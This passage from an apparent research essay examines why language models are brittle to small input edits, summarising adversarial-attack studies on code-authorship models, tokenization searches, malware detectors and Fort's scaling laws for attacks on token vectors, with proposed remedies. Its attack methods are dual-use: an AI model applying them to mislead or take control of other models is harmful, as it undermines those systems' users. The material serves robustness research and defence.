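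These figures don't separate punctuation from the rest of its group, and commas and hyphens were among the tokens most typical of those that remained. When the researchers also pruned the ordinary Wikipedia prompts, the tokens most typical of those deleted were "the", the comma, "of" and "a". The model could usually produce the same text without many of the function tokens in these prompts, as long as the last token stayed in place.

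## Whether reliance on a few tokens explains the brittleness

One explanation for brittleness is that models rely on a few tokens, and a small edit flips the output when it hits one of them. The argument has three steps:

1. For a given input, a few tokens account for most of the logit margin.
2. A small edit can delete or alter one of those tokens.
3. The margin then falls below zero, and the output flips.

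The tokens needn't be function tokens. The argument works equally well for a comma, a "nobody" or a variable name.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's margin is the sum of ten tokens' contributions. In one text, a single token contributes +1.4 and the other nine contribute −0.4 in total. In another, each token contributes +0.1. Both margins are 1.0. An edit can delete a token, which removes its contribution, or reverse it by substituting a token with an equal and opposite contribution.

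| | One key token | Ten equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Margin after deleting the most important token | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Fewest reversals that flip the output | 1 | 6 |
| Chance that reversing one random token flips it | 10% | 0% |
| Chance that reversing six random tokens flips it | 60% | 100% |

With ten equally weighted tokens, each reversal lowers the margin by 0.2, so five reversals bring it to zero and a sixth flips the output. Deletion alone can't flip it, because deleting all ten leaves a tie.

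An attacker who knows the key token therefore needs one edit instead of six. But in a text of 100 tokens, one random edit would hit that token only 1% of the time. Under heavy random damage, the text with one key token is even safer than the other. Reliance on a few tokens therefore explains brittleness to targeted attacks better than brittleness to typos, which can fall anywhere.

An edit can also add a token, which can flip the answer even when the model relies evenly on every token in the original text. If someone inserts a token that contributes −1.5 into the text with ten equal tokens, each contributing 0.1, the margin falls from 1.0 to −0.5. Attribution on the original text can't reveal this weakness because it scores only the tokens already there. Mateos Salles and colleagues created this kind of weakness on purpose when they tied added dates to one class of film reviews.

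### Even attributions in malware detectors

Security researchers tested a version of this explanation on much simpler models. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, studied detectors that classify an Android app as malicious or harmless from features such as the permissions it requests. An attacker can easily add features to a malicious app, but removing them may break it. The researchers measured how evenly each detector's attribution scores, r, were distributed. One of their measures was:

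evenness = sum of |r| / (number of scores × largest |r|)

In the worked example, ten equal tokens give 1.0 / (10 × 0.1) = 1. The text with one key token gives 1.8 / (10 × 1.4), or about 0.13.

One detector capped the weight that training could give to any feature. For one malicious app, its scores had an evenness of 0.53, and an attacker had to add 39 features to get past it. A detector without the cap had an evenness of 0.26, and 31 features were enough. The cap slightly lowered the detection rate on apps no attacker had altered.

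Melis and colleagues also compared apps within each detector. When the scores came from Integrated Gradients or gradient times input, apps with more evenly spread scores were usually harder to disguise. With the plain gradient, the pattern was unreliable and sometimes reversed.

The margin, or how far an app's malware score is above the detection threshold, may explain this result better than evenness does. Four of the five detectors were linear, and in a linear detector an added feature lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the app contains. The number of features an attacker must add depends on the margin and on which harmless-looking features the app already has. How evenly the existing features share the score doesn't matter by itself.

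The comparison between detectors is better evidence for spreading reliance. But in that comparison, the cap evens out the scores and also limits the influence of features the attacker has not yet added.

The relationship can also reverse, with more robust models relying on fewer inputs. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018), training simple models and image classifiers to withstand tiny changes to every input made their attributions sparser. Using fewer features helps against that kind of attack because each weak feature gives the attacker another way to change the output. Evenly spread attributions are therefore a sign of robustness only against attacks that change a few inputs.

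### Spread and concentrated attribution in code models

Su and colleagues' ablation test with different separators provides little evidence about the cause of brittleness. The closest direct test on language models uses program code. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven code models to identify which of 198 programmers wrote a solution to a puzzle on the website LeetCode. They also trained PbNN, an older type of neural network.

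GPT-4o then rewrote the programs in 28 ways, such as turning `for` loops into `while` loops, renaming variables or removing comments. The researchers discarded rewrites that failed LeetCode's tests or made the wrong changes, which left 35,498 of about 114,000. A rewrite counted as a successful attack if a model that had correctly identified the program's author no longer did.

To see what each model relied on, the researchers sorted tokens into 14 categories, such as comments, names, keywords and operators, and averaged the Integrated Gradients scores in each category. The last column of the table covers only programs that all seven language models identified correctly.

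| Model | Parameters | Main categories by attribution | Attack success | Success on shared programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | Spread over many | 15.72% | 10.96% |
| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | Spread over many | 16.64% | 11.22% |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | Spread over many | 17.83% | 13.40% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | Spread over many | 17.92% | 11.77% |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | Names, special tokens | 25.42% | 16.05% |
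| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | Special tokens, modifiers such as `public` | 28.74% | 19.20% |
| PbNN | Not given | Comments, preprocessor lines | 42.18% | Not given |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | Keywords | 56.57% | Not given |

The attacks fooled every model with spread attribution less often than any model with concentrated attribution. Dipongkor and colleagues reason that each rewrite changes only some categories, so a model with spread attribution can still use the rest.

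However, the two groups differ in more than attribution. The four models with spread attribution share the same size and basic design, and the two ContraBERT models are further-trained versions of the other two. The study therefore compares roughly one family of models with four dissimilar systems. Code Llama has the highest rate, but the researchers trained only 0.24% of its parameters because of memory limits, and they suggest this may explain its weakness.

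On the shared programs, the two groups ranked in the same order, but the gap between them narrowed. UniXcoder's rate exceeded the highest rate in the spread group by 7.5 points on all programs and by 2.65 points on the shared ones. Success also fell for all six models with published figures. Programs that every model gets right probably have wider margins, so differences in margin may explain part of the original gap.

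The proposed mechanism also fits some details poorly. The median rewrite changed 11 of the 14 categories, which often left few unchanged ones for any model to use. PbNN did badly against every family of rewrites, not just those that changed comments or preprocessor lines. DeepSeek-Coder's special tokens include markers that the tokenizer adds, which no rewrite of the program can alter. The most successful rewrites also changed the most lines, which would probably do more damage whatever a model relied on.

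Relying on many categories is also different from relying on many tokens. A model that used one comment, one operator and one bracket would count as spread across categories, while a model that used fifty different variable names would count as concentrated in one.

Spread attribution gave models little protection against ALERT, an attack that ranks variables by how much replacing each one lowers the model's confidence in the correct author, then searches for natural-sounding replacements that mislead the model. ALERT succeeded 67–80% of the time against five models, including all four with spread attribution. When GPT-4o renamed variables without such a search, it succeeded only 18–25% of the time against the same five. The choice of variables and new names apparently mattered much more than how widely a model spread its attribution.

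### Contrastive training

The ContraBERT models allow a fairer comparison, because each has the same size and design as the model it builds on. Their extra training is contrastive. It starts from a variant of a program that does the same thing, made for example by renaming variables, reordering statements or inserting code that never runs. Training then pulls the vector for the original, z, towards the vector for the variant, z⁺, and away from the vectors for other programs:

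loss = −log [e^(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ_j e^(s(z, z_j)/τ)]

Here, s measures the similarity of two vectors, τ is a fixed scale, and the sum runs over the variant and the other programs. Suppose there is one other program, with an s/τ of 0. If the variant's s/τ is 2, the loss is 0.13. If renaming the variables lowers that value to 0, the loss rises to 0.69, so training pushes the model to ignore the renaming.

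Contrastive training lowered the attack success rate from 17.83% to 15.72% for CodeBERT and from 17.92% to 16.64% for GraphCodeBERT. Dipongkor and colleagues found larger improvements for renamed variables, renamed functions and reordered statements, the rewrites most similar to the training variants. All four models spread their attribution widely, so a shift from concentrated to spread attribution can't explain these gains. Training a model on a type of edit seems to make it less sensitive to that type. But ALERT still succeeded at least 67% of the time against both ContraBERT models, even though their training included renaming.

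### Unfamiliar tokenization

A typo or an added space can break a familiar word into pieces that the model has rarely seen together. Researchers can isolate this effect by keeping every character the same and changing only the split. For example, if a tokenizer normally treats "revolution" as one token but also has "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" in its vocabulary, researchers can give the model those four tokens instead. No word is missing or altered, so the loss of a key word can't explain any drop in accuracy.

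Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words. Its accuracy was 94.0% when the text was split into tokens the normal way and 29.8 points lower when it was split randomly. When they searched for the split that most favoured a wrong answer over the right one, accuracy fell to 6.1%.

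Questions about spelling are an extreme case, because how a word is split into tokens determines how directly the model has access to its letters. On six ordinary benchmarks, random splits lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by only 1.9 to 7.4 points.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found fairly small losses for some models. Over 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splits, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. All three had been trained to follow instructions. Models without this training often produced misspelt nonsense, apparently because they treated the odd splits as misspellings and continued in the same style.

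Results for English may understate the problem. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested 27 languages in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. On average, random splits reduced performance from its normal level by 9.9% for Gemma-3-12B, 11.4% for Qwen3-8B and 23.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The drop was larger for languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces.

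Even so, unfamiliar splits are probably only part of the harm from a typo. Llama-3.1-8B lost about 12% of its performance in Zheng and colleagues' tests when the whole text was split randomly, but about 21% of its accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' tests when only one word in ten had a typo. The benchmarks differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that wrong letters do damage beyond the change in tokenization.

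The remedy based on this explanation is stochastic tokenization, which splits the training text in varied ways so that the model learns to treat the versions alike. An existing method, StochasTok, repeatedly picks a token and divides it into two smaller ones from the vocabulary. It can't produce every possible split. For example, it can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is a token. Steger and colleagues developed an alternative, Uniform-K, which makes all splits with a chosen number of extra cuts equally likely.

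With StochasTok and one extra cut for every two tokens, random splits lowered accuracy by 0.5 points instead of 29.8, and accuracy on normal text was 94.8%. Uniform-K raised accuracy under the searched attack from 6.1% to 69.6%. Ghosh and Jyothi found that fine-tuning on varied splits of English text also made models more robust in other languages. These methods probably would not help when an edit deletes a "not" or inserts a misleading word.

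### Small margins

A narrow margin can make an output brittle even when no single token contributes much. If ten tokens contribute +0.01 each, the evenness is 1 but the margin is only 0.1. An edit anywhere in the text that lowers the margin by 0.15 will flip the output.

Yu and colleagues found that the quarter of answers with the smallest margins accounted for most new errors, which supports this explanation. The explanation is incomplete, though, because the margin helps predict which answers will flip but doesn't explain why a misspelt word can change the margin more than a missing word does.

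One remedy is to flag answers with small margins for checking, and another is to combine several outputs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a committee of independently trained models that vote or average their results. Suppose that each model's margin is 0.2 and that an edit changes it by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. One model then flips about 25% of the time. Averaging nine models reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, so the averaged result flips about 2% of the time.

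That calculation assumes the edit affects each model independently. If a typo shifts all nine models' outputs in the same wrong direction, averaging won't help. Models trained on similar text may well share such weaknesses.

### The number of inputs an attacker controls

An attacker can also combine many small effects, even when no single number in the input matters much. Suppose the attacker can adjust 10,000 numbers in a model's input, each of which can move the margin up or down by 0.001. If every change lowers the margin, it falls by 10. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the margin typically moves by 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1.

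Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, proposes that the power of an attack depends on how much of the input the attacker controls compared with how much of the output they want to dictate. Fort tested this on texts made of random tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, the vector for each token has 2,048 numbers, and changing only the first token's vector could dictate about 120 tokens of the continuation. The number of tokens an attacker could dictate grew roughly in proportion to the number of vectors they controlled.

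Replacing whole tokens gives an attacker far less control than changing their vectors freely, because each position allows only about 50,000 choices. In a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, forcing one chosen next token took about 12 replacements, and forcing a longer sequence took about 8 for each token in it. Based on the number of available choices, Fort's theory predicts that replacing a token is about 0.2% as powerful as changing its vector freely. The measured figure was about 0.5%, which is fairly close for such a simple theory.

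Forcing a model to output an exact token is much harder than changing its answer to a multiple-choice question. Choosing one replacement token from 50,000 provides about 16 bits of input. At Fort's average rate of about 8 bits of input per bit of output, that replacement would control about two bits, enough to pick one of four answers. Fort's rate comes from a small model and random text, so this is a large extrapolation, but it is consistent with attacks that need only one added word.

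The account applies mainly to edits that someone has searched for. It can explain why Chan and colleagues' chosen replacements did more damage than random ones at the same positions, and why ALERT's names did more damage than GPT-4o's. It doesn't explain why random typos do so much damage, because their small effects should mostly cancel out.

The remedies are to limit how much of the input outsiders can change and to train models on attacks found by search. Some systems insert images or retrieved documents into a model as vectors instead of text. According to Fort, these systems need particular care because changing vectors gives much more control than changing text, and whoever supplies the material may gain that control.

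### How to tell the explanations apart

All four explanations can be true of the same flip. For example, a typo that an attacker chose from thousands may change a key word and split it into unfamiliar tokens, in a question where the model's top answer was only slightly more probable than the next. But each explanation makes a prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Remedies |
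|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a few tokens | At equal margins, edits to high-scoring tokens flip far more outputs than similar edits elsewhere | Limit the influence of any one token; remove spurious correlations from training data |
| Unfamiliar tokenization | Outputs flip when the split changes but every character stays the same | Stochastic tokenization |
| Small margins | The same narrow-margin answers flip whichever token the edit hits | Flag close answers; combine several outputs |
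| Many inputs under an attacker's control | Searched edits gain more over random ones as the attacker controls more of the input, even if no token scores high | Restrict untrusted input; train on searched attacks |

One experiment could test these predictions together. Researchers would group questions by margin, then edit one high-scoring or one low-scoring token in each. Some edits would change only how the text is split into tokens, some would use a random replacement, and some would use a replacement found by search. If reliance on a few tokens were the main cause of the brittleness, the choice of token would affect the flip rate more than the type of edit or the size of the margin.

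Researchers could run part of this test on Dipongkor and colleagues' programs. UniXcoder relied heavily on names, so renaming should fool it more often than rewrites that change the same number of lines but leave the names alone. The difference should be smaller for CodeBERT, whose attribution was more spread out. Comparing only programs with similar margins would help separate the effect of what a model relies on from the effect of its initial confidence.
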